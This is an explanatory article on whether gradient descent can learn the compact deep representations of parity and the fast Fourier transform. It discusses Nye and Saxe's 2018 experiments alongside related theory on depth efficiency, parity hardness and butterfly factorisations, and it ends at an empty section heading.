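# Andrew Saxe and Maxwell Nye on whether efficient deep representations are learnable

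## The question: does training find the compact solutions that deep networks have?

*Are Efficient Deep Representations Learnable?* (2018) is a short paper by Maxwell Nye, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Andrew Saxe, then at Harvard. They presented it on 30 April 2018 at a workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. Theorists had already proved that deep networks can compute many functions with far fewer parts than shallow ones, and they often cited these proofs to explain why deep learning works. The proofs show that such compact networks exist, and Nye and Saxe asked whether training finds them. They took two functions with well-known compact solutions, parity and the fast Fourier transform, and found that training reached those solutions only when it started very close to them.

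A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers (the weights), adds up the results and its own constant (the bias), and applies a fixed curve called the activation function to the sum. Two common curves are the sigmoid, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns a negative sum into zero and leaves a positive sum unchanged. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. A shallow network has one hidden layer, and a deep network has several.

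Training sets a network's weights, starting from an initialisation that is usually random. It measures the network's error on examples. Gradient descent then computes which way to change each weight to lower the error, moves all the weights slightly in that direction, and repeats the step many thousands of times. Each step uses only the slope of the error at the current weights. A much better set of weights may lie elsewhere without affecting that slope, so where training ends depends on where it starts.

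### Depth efficiency

A network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it has enough neurons, so extra layers don't expand what networks can compute in principle. They can reduce the number of neurons needed, and "depth efficiency" refers to cases where the reduction is large.

Multiplication is the cleanest example. To multiply eight numbers, multiply them in pairs, which gives four products, then multiply those in pairs, then multiply the last two. That makes seven pairwise products on three levels, and for n numbers it makes n − 1. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, showed that a pairwise product costs four neurons. For a smooth activation function σ whose second derivative at zero is σ₂ (and not itself zero),

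uv ≈ [σ(u+v) + σ(−u−v) − σ(u−v) − σ(−u+v)] / 4σ₂.

For small u and v, each neuron's output is close to a constant plus a linear term plus a squared term. The constants and linear terms cancel, leaving a result proportional to (u+v)² − (u−v)², which is 4uv. The approximation is good only for small numbers, but the first weights can shrink the inputs and the last weights can scale the result back up. Perfect accuracy would take infinitely large weights. Lin and colleagues note that gradient descent cannot reach those, though shrinking the inputs by a factor of about ten already works reasonably well.

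The same trick works for n numbers in a single hidden layer, at a price. The layer needs one neuron for every way of choosing signs in the sum ±x₁ ± x₂ … ± xₙ, and there are 2^n ways. Lin and colleagues proved that no smaller hidden layer will do. For 32 numbers the tree has 31 products and so 124 neurons, while the single layer needs 4,294,967,296. (They print 160 for the tree, which does not match their own formula of 4n; the comparison hardly suffers.)

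Their proof covers smooth activation functions whose Taylor coefficients up to degree n are all nonzero, and a network counts as multiplying if its Taylor expansion agrees with the product up to that degree. Rolnick and Tegmark (2017), in *The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions*, obtained the same 2^n for smooth activations under the more usual requirement that the network come within any chosen error of the product over a whole range of inputs. They also covered intermediate depths by multiplying in groups larger than two. For 16 numbers, one hidden layer takes 65,536 neurons. Their construction takes 80 with two hidden layers, multiplying in groups of four, and 60 with four hidden layers, multiplying in pairs, so nearly all the saving comes from adding the second layer.

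### Parity, the XOR tree and what they cost

Nye and Saxe did not train networks to multiply real numbers. The closest task they studied is parity, which means deciding whether the number of ones among n bits is odd. If we write each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, parity becomes the product of the bits, which is −1 when the number of ones is odd and +1 when it is even.

The compact solution is again a tree, now of XOR gates. An XOR gate takes two bits and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. For the eight bits 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0, four gates on the bottom level compare neighbouring pairs and output 1, 0, 0, 1. Two gates on the next level turn these into 1 and 1, and the top gate turns those into 0, which is correct because the number of ones, four, is even. The tree has seven gates on three levels. A single neuron cannot act as an XOR gate, because its output only rises or only falls as its weighted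 sum grows. Three neurons together can. One detects that at least one bit is on, another detects that both are, and the third responds when the first is active and the second is not. The number of neurons in the whole tree is therefore proportional to n.

Bengio and LeCun (2007) brought parity into the case for deep learning in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*. Most machine learning at the time used shallow methods, mainly kernel machines, which compare a new input with stored training examples and add up the weighted matches. Bengio and LeCun wanted to show how inefficient such methods can be. Parity suited this because it is simple to state and varies as fast as a function of bits can, since flipping any one bit flips the answer. In a circuit with a layer of AND gates followed by a single OR gate, each AND gate can recognise only one exact pattern of bits, because no bit can be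 ignored. The circuit therefore needs an AND gate for every pattern with an odd number of ones. For 8 bits, that is 128 AND gates, compared with 7 XOR gates in the tree. For 32 bits, it is more than two billion, compared with 31. Bengio and LeCun stated a similar exponential growth in the size of kernel machines that use the common Gaussian kernel.

Bengio and LeCun also gave the fast Fourier transform (FFT) as an example of the same effect without any nonlinearity. It computes the discrete Fourier transform, a linear map from n samples of a signal to n frequency components. Doing this in one step takes n² multiplications, while the FFT spreads the work over log₂ n steps and needs about ½ n log₂ n. For 1,024 samples, that is about 5,120 multiplications instead of 1,048,576. Neither example guaranteed anything about training, and they wrote that most researchers still found deep networks difficult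 to train.

Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2017), in *Why and When Can Deep*, moved from examples to a class, compositional functions, which combine simple functions of only a few inputs each. With eight variables, for example, four functions might each take two variables, two more take the results in pairs, and one takes the last two results. If each of these functions has m continuous derivatives and the network must come within ε of the target, a deep network with the same tree needs on the order of (n − 1)·ε^(−2/m) neurons, where n is the number of variables. A shallow network that must approximate any equally smooth function of n variables needs on the order of ε^(−n/m), and Poggio and colleagues showed that this is the best possible. With n = 8, m = 1 and ε = 0.1, and leaving out constants, the deep network needs 700 neurons and the shallow one needs 100 million.

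The figure for shallow networks is a worst case over all smooth functions, compositional or not. Showing a gap between shallow and deep networks for one particular compositional function requires a separate proof, such as the one for the product, which Poggio and colleagues call the prototypical compositional function. They also point out that the network's wiring only has to contain the tree, not match it exactly. This makes the theory apply to more networks, but gradient descent then has to find the right connections among many superfluous ones.

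*Position* (2025) proves that every function a computer can evaluate efficiently is compositional, meaning that it combines a manageable number of functions with few inputs each. If so, compositionality is unlikely to distinguish the functions that deep networks learn from those they don't. Nye and Saxe's abstract had already suggested that theory needs some further restriction.

Nye and Saxe study two functions, parity and the Fourier transform. They write that parity takes on the order of 2^n neurons in a shallow network and n in a deep one, and that the Fourier transform takes on the order of n² connections in one layer and n log n in several. The 2^n figure is correct for circuits of AND and OR gates, but not for the neurons that people train.

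Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, constructed a network with one hidden layer of about 3n/2 ReLU neurons that can compute any parity of n bits. For the parity of all n bits, every hidden neuron receives their sum, s. For each even number 2i, three neurons with biases −(2i − ½), −2i and −(2i + ½) feed the output with weights 1, −2 and 1. Together they form a triangular bump that is ½ high at s = 2i and zero at every other whole number. The bumps add up to ½ when s is even and 0 when it is odd, and rescaling turns these values into +1 and −1. For 8 bits the even sums are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, so fifteen neurons suffice. Setting the weights from some bits to zero gives the parity of the remaining bits.

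The construction works because a neuron can add up its inputs, which an AND gate cannot do. There are 2^n patterns of n bits but only n + 1 possible sums, and parity depends only on the sum. Bengio and LeCun knew this. Their list of ways to compute parity includes two shallow circuits with n counting gates in the first layer, which they took from Minsky and Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Later work overlooked the point. Poggio and colleagues state as a proposition that deep networks represent parity with exponentially fewer units than shallow ones, relying on a theorem by Johan Håstad about logic circuits. The construction by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues shows that this proposition is false for ReLU neurons.

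None of this affects the result on multiplying real numbers, where the network must be right over a continuous range rather than in only n + 1 cases. Nor does it affect other proven gaps, some of which hold for ReLU networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes one in which repeated composition folds a line into a sawtooth with more teeth than a shallow network of moderate size can reproduce. The same text advises reading every such result as a lower bound against a particular class of competing networks, and this is where the parity figure was wrong. The tree and the bumps differ in size by at most a constant factor, so parity is poor evidence for the advantage of depth. It is still a fair test of whether gradient descent can find a small deep solution, since one exists and its exact weights are available.

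### Three questions that are easy to run together

Does a compact solution exist? Does training learn the function, meaning that it reaches low error on new inputs, whatever weights it finds? Does training find the compact representation, meaning weights that are accurate and as compact as the known solution?

The theorems on depth efficiency answer only the question of whether compact deep representations exist. The answer to that question can be yes even if the answers to the other two are no. Training can also learn a function without finding its compact representation. For example, a deep linear network can compute the Fourier transform perfectly with nearly all its weights in use, and so gain nothing from its depth. Lin and colleagues similarly distinguished between what a network can express, how many resources it needs, and how quickly it can learn good parameters, but their paper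 covers only the first two.

Nye and Saxe used different criteria for success in their two experiments. For parity, they measured error on new inputs, so a network could pass with any accurate solution, compact or not. For the Fourier transform, they required both low error and sparsity, meaning that most weights are zero. A network that failed on parity therefore did not learn the function at all, but one that failed on the Fourier transform may have learned it with more nonzero weights than necessary, which would be a much milder criticism of gradient descent.

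Researchers still consider it an open problem whether networks can efficiently learn what they can efficiently represent. *Going deep, reaching further* (2026), a study of what Boltzmann machines (networks that represent probability distributions) can represent efficiently, raises this question at its end.

### The noise test

If a network trained from random weights failed, the reason would be unclear, because the network might be unable to represent the solution or training might drift away from it. Nye and Saxe ruled out these possibilities by starting from the solution. In both experiments, they set the weights by hand so that the network computed the target exactly. They then added Gaussian noise, trained the network with a standard form of gradient descent, and checked where it ended up. They repeated this with increasing amounts of noise.

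The variance of the noise controls how far from the known solution training begins. If training recovers the solution, the starting point was inside its basin of attraction, the region of starting weights from which training ends at that solution. The largest noise from which training can recover roughly measures the basin's width. Recovery from small noise also shows that the hand-coded weights are a minimum of the error. In both experiments the basin existed but was too small for ordinary random starting weights to fall into it.

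Even if the basin around the hand-coded solution is small, training might still find a compact solution, because there are many equivalent ones. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the function or the loss. All but the smallest networks have an astronomical number of such copies, each with its own basin, and a random start needs to land in only one of them. The runs with heavy noise test this possibility. The noise overwhelms the hand-coded weights, so these runs amount to ordinary training from a random start and could succeed by reaching any of the copies.

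## Parity: the experiment and why training fails

Nye and Saxe built their XOR tree from sigmoid neurons. The sigmoid is s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and they multiplied each neuron's sum by 10 before applying it, which makes the rise from 0 to 1 much steeper. They did not print their weights, but these three neurons illustrate how such a gate can work on two bits a and b:

h₁ = s(10(a + b − 0.5))

h₂ = s(10(a + b − 1.5))

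output = s(10(h₁ − h₂ − 0.5))

For the bits 1 and 0, h₁ is s(5), or 0.993, and h₂ is s(−5), or 0.007. The output is then s(4.87), about 0.99. For 1 and 1, h₁ and h₂ are both close to 1, so they nearly cancel and the output is s(−4.93), about 0.01. Two zeros give the same output. The small errors do not build up from gate to gate, because the next gate's steep sigmoids give almost the same outputs for 0.99 and 0.01 as for 1 and 0. A tree of these gates for 32 bits has 31 gates, or 93 neurons in ten layers.

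### The experiment

After adding noise to the hand-coded weights, Nye and Saxe trained the network to minimise the mean squared error. They used Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, with a learning rate of 0.0001. Each step used 1,000 new random bit strings, and other batch sizes gave similar results. For 32-bit strings they trained for 100,000 steps, which used 100 million inputs, or at most 2.3% of the 4.3 billion possible.

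The error fell to zero only when the noise was small, and networks for 16, 64 and 128 bits behaved similarly. There are only 65,536 strings of 16 bits, and 500 batches would include nearly all of them, so the 16-bit network failed to fit even the inputs it trained on. A shortage of examples therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

In a follow-up experiment, Nye and Saxe gave the network the correct wiring by training only the weights and biases that are nonzero in the hand-coded solution and keeping all other weights at zero. With the illustrative gate above, this would cut the adjustable numbers for 32 bits from 2,139 to 279. The basin of attraction grew, but training still failed from typical random starting values.

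Some arithmetic that is not in their paper suggests why the correct wiring is not enough. If the bits are written as +1 and −1, and each gate computes an exact function of its two inputs x and y, then an XOR gate outputs xy and an AND gate outputs ½(1 + x + y − xy). The coefficient of xy has size 1 for XOR and its negation, ½ for every other gate that uses both inputs, and 0 for a gate that ignores an input. Each bit enters the tree only once, so the correlation between the tree's output and the true parity is the product of these coefficients over all 31 gates. If ten gates are wrong, the correlation is at most 1/1,024, and correcting one of them raises this limit only to 1/512. If all 31 are wrong, correcting one changes the correlation by less than one billionth. Training gets a usable signal only once most of the gates are nearly right, which fits both the existence of a basin and its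 small size.

On its own, the experiment cannot separate the difficulty of parity from the difficulty of training a network like this one. The network was deep, had no spare neurons, and used steep sigmoids, which are almost flat over most of their range. In the gate above, a neuron that has settled near 0 or 1 responds about forty times less to a change in its input than one at the midpoint. Such networks can be hard to train on any task, and Nye and Saxe report no run in which the same network learned an easier function from random weights.

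### Other tests

Nye and Saxe wrote that whether deep networks can learn parity had "never been directly investigated to our knowledge", but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had tested parity learning in 2017. They picked a random subset of the bits and trained a network to output the parity of that subset. The network had one hidden layer with ten ReLU neurons for each input bit, which was more than enough to represent the answer. Accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as the number of bits grew, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than guessing. This network was shallow, whereas Nye and Saxe's claim was about deep ones, but the same 2017 paper also describes a deep network trained to output the parity of the labels of several images. That network stopped making progress as the number of images grew.

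*SATNet* (2019) describes a later test on full parity. An LSTM, a network that reads its input one item at a time, was trained on strings of 20 and 40 bits with only the final answer as feedback. After 100 passes through the training data, its error rate was at best 0.476, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had cited the original 1997 paper on LSTMs as evidence that a suitable LSTM can solve full parity, so the set-up evidently matters a great deal. In the same experiment, a chain of trainable logic layers reached zero error within 20 passes. All the layers shared one set of weights, so training had to find only one XOR gate instead of 19 or 39.

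These failures occur in ReLU networks and LSTMs as well as in networks with steep sigmoids, so Nye and Saxe's choice of neuron is unlikely to have been the only problem.

### Why gradients say little about a hidden subset

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also explained their result mathematically. Let χ_S(x) be the product of the bits in the hidden subset S, which is the target. Let p(x) be the network's output, and let g(x) be the list of slopes that give how much p(x) changes with each weight. The squared loss is the average of ½(p(x) − χ_S(x))² over all inputs. Its gradient is

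E[p(x)g(x)] − E[χ_S(x)g(x)],

where E stands for the average over inputs. The first term is the same for every target. Only the second term depends on S, so it contains everything that the gradient can reveal about the subset.

For a single weight j, the second term is the average of χ_S(x)g_j(x), which is a Fourier coefficient of g_j. Any function of n bits is a weighted sum of the 2^n possible parities, and its Fourier coefficients are the weights in that sum. For two bits, the parities are 1, x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂. Two different parities are uncorrelated, because their product is the parity of the bits that belong to exactly one of the two subsets, and this is +1 as often as −1. As with perpendicular directions in Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of the coefficients add up to the mean square of the whole function:

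Σ_S E[χ_S(x)g_j(x)]² = E[g_j(x)²].

There are 2^n subsets, so the average squared coefficient is 2^(−n) E[g_j(x)²]. If we add this up over all the weights, the average squared size of the informative part of the gradient is 2^(−n) times the mean squared size of g.

For a hidden subset of 32 bits, the informative part is typically 1/65,536 of the size of g. Averaging over 1,000 random examples leaves a sampling error of roughly 1/32 of the size of g, about two thousand times larger than the informative part. The derivation does not depend on the network's architecture, so extra layers do not help unless they make g exponentially large. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved the same bound for a family of classification losses that includes the hinge loss from their experiment.

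Their argument has roots in the theory of statistical queries. In this model, a learning algorithm has no access to individual examples and can request only averages over the data, which it receives with small errors. Michael Kearns proved in 1998 that no efficient algorithm restricted to such queries can learn hidden-subset parity. Gradient descent on large batches fits the model because a gradient is an average. The data still contain enough information to identify the subset. Each example gives one linear equation, in arithmetic modulo 2, about which bits belong to the subset. A few more than n examples are usually enough to solve the equations by Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time.

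Whether gradient descent can learn parity also depends on the batch size. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved that noisy gradient descent on full gradients or very large batches cannot efficiently learn hidden-subset parity, whatever the starting weights. For training with one example per step, they constructed starting weights that let gradient descent imitate any efficient learning algorithm, including one that learns parity. The construction effectively builds a computer into the network, and Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to use it. But it shows that a proof that training fails must restrict either the starting weights or how training uses its examples.

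### Full parity depends on the starting weights

None of this settles the case Nye and Saxe studied. The bound applies to the average over 2^n possible targets, and the coefficient for full parity, which is one fixed function, could be far above that average. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that the difficulty comes from the random choice of subset. In the statistical-query model, a single known function is trivial to learn because the algorithm can output it without making any queries.

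Abbe and Sandon can extend their result from a random subset to a fixed one, but the extension also does not cover full parity. Independent random starting weights have the same distribution for every bit, so relabelling the bits doesn't affect how well training works. Learning the parity of one particular set of 16 bits out of 32 is therefore as hard as learning it for a random one of the 601,080,390 sets of that size. But there is only one set of 32 bits out of 32, so relabelling gives back the same function and the argument yields no bound.

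In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) studied full parity in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They found that gradient descent learns full parity if each hidden weight starts at +1 or −1 with equal probability, but fails if the weights start from a Gaussian distribution, as is common in practice.

The +1 and −1 weights work because each neuron's weighted sum gives the number of mismatches between the input bits and the signs of its weights. The sum is n when every bit matches, and each mismatch lowers it by 2. Whether the number of mismatches is odd or even gives the parity of the input, up to a sign that depends only on the neuron's weights. After the ReLU, the neuron's output still has a correlation with parity of order 1/√n. For 50 bits, their formula gives about 0.057, while the typical coefficient over all 2^50 subsets is about 0.00000015. A single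 gradient step on the output weights gives every neuron the right sign, and the neurons together then produce the correct answer.

In the simplest version of the theorem, only the output weights change, starting from zero, and the biases have convenient values. The loss is the correlation loss, which is the negative of the product of the output and the correct answer. On the order of n⁴ hidden neurons are then enough to classify all 2^n inputs correctly after one step, except with exponentially small probability. Abbe and colleagues also proved a version for the hinge loss in which both layers train on one example at a time, for polynomially many steps in n. This version holds even with Gaussian noise on the starting weights, with a standard deviation up to order 1/n.

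The negative theorem covers networks that start from Gaussian weights and train on the correlation loss by full-batch gradient descent with some added noise. If such a network has fewer than exponentially many neurons and trains for fewer than exponentially many steps, its performance stays exponentially close to guessing. The proof compares the gradient for parity with the gradient for random labels. With Gaussian starting weights, these gradients are so close that the added noise hides the difference, and training on parity follows nearly the same course as training on random labels. Abbe and colleagues could follow that course exactly only for the correlation loss, so the theorem does not cover the squared error that Nye and Saxe used.

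Their experiments go beyond these conditions. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 512, 512 and 64 ReLU neurons on the parity of 50 bits, using the hinge loss and batches of 64. Accuracy fell as they added more Gaussian noise to the +1 and −1 starting weights. At noise levels of 0.1 and 0.2, the network still learned something on 50 bits, but not on 100 or more. A network with a single hidden layer of 512 neurons and the squared loss behaved similarly. Training also failed from other simple starting weights, including weights drawn from −2, −1, 1 and 2 and weights with a fraction set to zero. The counting argument explains these failures, because a weight of 2 counts one mismatch as two and a weight of zero leaves a bit out.

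Ordinary gradient descent can learn full parity, contrary to what Nye and Saxe's abstract suggests, but only from unusual starting weights. Nye and Saxe used random Gaussian weights, from which training fails. The networks that succeed learn parity without finding the compact XOR tree. For 50 bits, the tree needs 49 gates, or about 150 neurons, each connected to only a few others. The successful network in the theorem has one layer of order 50⁴ neurons, which is 6.25 million before constants, each connected to all the bits. It is similar to the shallow circuits that compute parity by counting, but much larger.

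### A flat saddle in place of a bad minimum

One possible explanation for the failure with the correct wiring is that training gets stuck in a local minimum, a point where every small change to the weights raises the error although better weights exist elsewhere. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility in a related model, the tree tensor network, in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*.

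This model represents each bit as a pair of numbers, (1, 0) for 0 and (0, 1) for 1. Each gate combines two such pairs into a new pair using an adjustable table of eight numbers. The output is linear in each input pair taken separately, so there is no activation function. An XOR gate is a table of four ones and four zeros, and n − 1 such gates in a tree compute the parity of all n bits exactly. As in Nye and Saxe's follow-up experiment, the wiring is already correct, and training only has to find the numbers in each gate's table.

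Furman and colleagues proved that, under the squared loss, this model has no bad local minima among "minimum-norm" points, for parity or any other function the tree can represent. A point is minimum-norm if no other weights with the same output have a smaller sum of squares. Continuous gradient descent that starts at a minimum-norm point stays among such points. Bad minima can exist elsewhere, and they constructed one for a different target. Even from a bad minimum, some path always leads to a lower loss without the loss first rising.

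They located the difficulty in learning parity at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. There, every number in every table is ½, so the network gives both answers equal weight whatever the input. Its correlation with parity stays exactly zero unless all n/2 gates at the bottom of the tree and the one at the top change together. The improvement is therefore at most a product of n/2 + 1 small changes. For 32 bits, a move of length r lowers the loss by at most a constant times r¹⁷, while at an ordinary saddle the improvement is of order r². Furman and colleagues describe this as a saddle of order at least n/2. They conjecture that the true order is n − 2, which would mean that every gate has to change, and their numerical checks for 4 and 8 bits agree.

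This flatness makes progress extremely slow. Near an ordinary saddle, a small downhill displacement grows exponentially, so halving the initial distance from the saddle adds only a fixed amount to the escape time. If the loss falls as r¹⁷, halving that distance multiplies the escape time by 2¹⁵, or 32,768. These estimates assume that training follows the exact gradient. Noise from small batches might speed up the escape, but Furman and colleagues leave a rigorous analysis of that case to future work. They also do not show that training from random weights comes near this saddle.

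The need for many gates to change together is the part of the analysis that best carries over to Nye and Saxe's sigmoid networks. In any tree of smooth gates where each bit enters once, if the bottom gates respond only weakly to their inputs, the output's correlation with parity is at most a constant times the product of n/2 small factors. This bound matches the earlier arithmetic for exact gates and makes flat regions a plausible cause of the failure with fixed wiring. The theorem about local minima does not carry over, because its proof depends on the gates being linear in each input. Researchers have found bad local minima in some ordinary nonlinear networks. Neither result applies directly to the main experiment, where every neuron could connect to all the neurons in the layer below, because that network is not a tree.

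## The fast Fourier transform: the experiment and a later success

Nye and Saxe's second task should be easier than parity, because it is linear and has n outputs to learn from instead of one. For a signal with samples x₀ to xₙ₋₁, the component of the discrete Fourier transform (DFT) at frequency k measures how strongly the signal oscillates at that frequency. It is

Xₖ = Σₘ xₘ ω^(km), with ω = e^(−2πi/n),

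where m runs from 0 to n − 1. The number ω is complex and has size 1, and multiplying by it rotates a number by one nth of a full circle. The n² factors ω^(km) form the DFT matrix, which has no zeros.

For four samples, ω is −i, and the DFT matrix is the product of three emptier matrices:

```
1   1   1   1       1  0   1   0       1   1  0   0       1  0  0  0
1  −i  −1   i   =   0  1   0  −i   ·   1  −1  0   0   ·   0  0  1  0
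1  −1   1  −1       1  0  −1   0       0   0  1   1       0  1  0  0
1   i  −1  −i       0  1   0   i       0   0  1  −1       0  0  0  1
```

The rightmost matrix puts the even-numbered samples before the odd-numbered ones. The middle matrix computes x₀ + x₂, x₀ − x₂, x₁ + x₃ and x₁ − x₃, and the left one combines these into the four components. For the samples 1, 2, 3 and 4, the sums and differences are 4, −2, 6 and −2, and the components are 10, −2 + 2i, −2 and −2 − 2i. The middle and left matrices are called butterflies, and each has two nonzero entries in every row. The reordering doesn't need its own layer, because rearranging the columns of the middle matrix has the same effect.

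The FFT repeats this split. A transform of size n becomes two transforms of size n/2, one on the even-numbered samples and one on the odd-numbered ones, followed by a butterfly that combines their results. If n is a power of two, this gives log₂ n butterflies with 2n nonzero weights each.

| n | DFT matrix, n² | FFT, 2n log₂ n |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 32 | 1,024 | 320 |
| 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 20,480 |

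The FFT has as many weights as the full Fourier transform matrix at n = 4, but only about a fiftieth as many at n = 1,024. Applying its 20,480 weights at that size takes only 5,120 multiplications, because the four weights that link a pair of inputs to a pair of outputs have the form 1, 1, w and −w.

### The experiment

Nye and Saxe used a deep linear network, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. The whole network therefore computes a single matrix W, the product of the layers' matrices. They ran the same noise test as for parity, again with Adam.

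Because the problem is linear, they could train on the equivalent of unlimited data. If the inputs are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected squared error equals the sum of the squared differences between the entries of W and those of the DFT matrix. Feeding in the n inputs that have a 1 in one position and 0 elsewhere gives every entry of W. For n = 32, a batch of these 32 inputs therefore gives the exact gradient of the expected error, so a shortage of examples cannot explain a failure.

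Deep linear networks can readily learn the transform itself. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli had worked out how gradient descent trains such networks from small random weights. The error stays on long plateaus and then drops quickly. Saxe explains in *Précis of Deep linear neural networks* that each drop comes from learning an independent component of the target matrix. The components of the DFT are all equally strong, so none is too weak to learn.

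The difficulty is finding a sparse solution, because the squared error depends only on W, and there are endless ways to split W into layers. With five 32-by-32 layers, four can be almost any matrices, and the fifth can be chosen so that the product is still W. The exact solutions thus form a 4,096-dimensional surface in a 5,120-dimensional space, and almost all of them are dense, meaning they have no zeros. A dense solution has five times as many weights as the DFT matrix alone.

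Nye and Saxe therefore added a penalty that favours sparse layers:

Loss = E[‖y − FFT(x)‖²] + β Σⱼ ‖Wⱼ‖₁².

Here y is the network's output for input x, β sets the strength of the penalty, and ‖Wⱼ‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in layer j. The slope of this penalty is the same for every nonzero weight in a layer, so it keeps pushing even very small weights toward zero. With a penalty on the squares of the individual weights, this push would weaken as the weights shrank.

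For n = 32, Saxe and Nye then tested whether the trained networks were sparse by setting the smallest weights to zero and measuring the error again. This pruning lowered the error if training had started near the FFT, which indicates that the small weights were only deviations from the correct sparse solution. When training had started farther away, any pruning raised the error.

In a second test, Nye and Saxe compared networks of different sizes. They pruned each network by the optimal amount, counted the remaining weights and divided the count by n log n. This ratio is constant for the FFT (2 with base-2 logarithms) and equals n for log₂ n dense layers. Networks that started near the FFT matched its constant ratio, but those that started farther away or from random weights did not. The abstract's statement that a deep linear network "does not learn the fast Fourier transform" refers to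 this failure to find the fast algorithm.

### Whether the penalty favours the FFT

This result would be clearer evidence against gradient descent if the FFT had a lower loss than denser solutions. The following calculation, which is not in Nye and Saxe's paper, compares the FFT's loss with that of one denser solution.

The usual unitary scaling divides the DFT matrix by √n, which keeps the Euclidean length of the signal unchanged. For n = 4, this divides each of the two butterfly layers by √2. Each layer then has eight nonzero entries of size 0.707 and an L1 norm of 5.66. Squaring that norm gives a penalty of 32 per layer, or 64 in total.

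Two layers can also compute the DFT if one holds the whole DFT matrix and the other holds the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. The DFT layer has 16 entries of size ½ and a norm of 8, and the identity layer has a norm of 4, so the penalty is 64 + 16 = 80. But dividing the DFT layer by √2 and multiplying the identity layer by √2 leaves their product unchanged and gives both a norm of 5.66. The penalty is then 64, the same as for the FFT.

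The tie holds for every power of two. Rescaling can always make the layers' norms equal, which minimizes the sum of their squares for a fixed product, so only the products need to be compared. The number of layers is L = log₂ n.

- In the FFT, each layer has 2n entries of size 1/√2 and so a norm of √2·n. The product of the norms is (√2·n)^L, which equals √n·n^L because 2^L = n.
- In the alternative, the DFT layer has n² entries of size 1/√n and so a norm of n√n. The other L − 1 layers are identities with norm n. The product is again √n·n^L.

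Both solutions have a penalty of 2n² log₂ n. For n = 32 that is 10,240, although the FFT has 320 nonzero weights and the alternative has 1,152. The two networks compute the same matrix, so their squared errors are equal and their total loss is the same for every β. Networks that merge only some neighbouring butterflies and fill the spare layers with identities also have this loss.

These sums use the size of each complex weight, and Nye and Saxe do not say how they coded complex numbers. A common method replaces each complex weight a + bi with a two-by-two block of the real weights a, b, −b and a. Chaumette, Gribonval and Riccietti (2026) also use it in *On the Real Part of Butterfly Factorizations, with Application to Fast Transforms*. With this method, the L1 norm depends on |a| + |b|, and for the standard FFT weights and n = 32, the dense alternative's penalty is about 6% lower than the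 FFT's.

With either coding, this penalty does not single out the FFT, but the calculation does not show which solution the networks reached in training. Those that started far from the FFT probably reached some dense solution other than the alternative one, because any pruning harmed them. In the alternative solution, stray small weights could be pruned from the identity layers without harm.

### Training with the butterfly pattern built in

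A year later, Dao, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Fast Algorithms for Linear Transforms Using Butterfly Factorizations*, used gradient training to recover the FFT from random initial weights. They fixed which entries of each butterfly could be nonzero, so training had to find only the values of those entries and the initial reordering. They minimised the squared difference from the whole DFT matrix, the same error that Nye and Saxe used, up to scale, but added no sparsity penalty. They also made the repeated blocks within each butterfly share weights, as in the FFT, which left about 4n adjustable entries, or 4,096 for n = 1,024.

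The reordering was harder to set up, because gradient descent requires quantities that can change gradually. Dao and colleagues allowed three choices at each of the log₂ n levels: whether to separate even positions from odd ones, whether to reverse the first half, and whether to reverse the second half. They replaced each choice with a weighted average of the rearranged list and the original, with weights p and 1 − p, and trained p. For 1,024 samples, these choices give about a billion combinations, a tiny fraction of all possible orders. Trained networks typically put at least 99% of the weight on one reordering. Some learned the standard FFT reordering, and others learned unconventional ones that also allow an exact factorisation.

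The typical error per entry (the root mean square) was 0.0000087 for n = 32 and 0.000057 for n = 1,024. Dao and colleagues stopped training once it fell below 0.0001, which they describe as recovery to machine precision. That description is generous, since the error for n = 1,024 is about 0.2% of the size of the scaled DFT matrix's entries, which is 0.031. Still, the butterfly pattern is far too restrictive to fit just any matrix this well. On a matrix of random numbers of the same size, the error was 0.031, as large as the entries.

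These figures come from the best runs. Dao and colleagues used Hyperband, an automatic search that tries many settings and drops the weak ones early, to select the learning rate and the random seed for the starting weights. They do not report how often a random start succeeded. Their method also failed to learn convolution at n = 1,024, although it can represent convolution exactly with two sets of butterflies. The error was 0.019, compared with 0.000063 at n = 512.

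In Nye and Saxe's parity experiment, by contrast, fixing the correct connections was not enough. A likely reason is that the DFT provides a much more detailed training signal. Once the reordering is fixed, a butterfly network has exactly one path from each input to each output, so each entry of W is the product of the weights along one path, of which there are five when n = 32. Training compares all 1,024 entries with their targets separately, and each weight affects at least 16 of them. The XOR tree for 32 bits has a single output, and its correlation with the right answer depends on all 31 gates at once.

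No theorem yet explains why gradient training succeeds here. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* and later work on deep linear networks mostly assume that all the weights can change. *Sparse Linear Networks with a Fixed Butterfly Structure* (2020) points out that the general convergence analysis does not apply to butterfly layers. The experiments also do not show whether training could find the butterfly pattern itself. Dao and colleagues considered searching over all products of matrices with a limited total number of nonzero weights, but judged this infeasible because choosing which weights to keep is a discrete problem.

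### Factorisation without gradient descent

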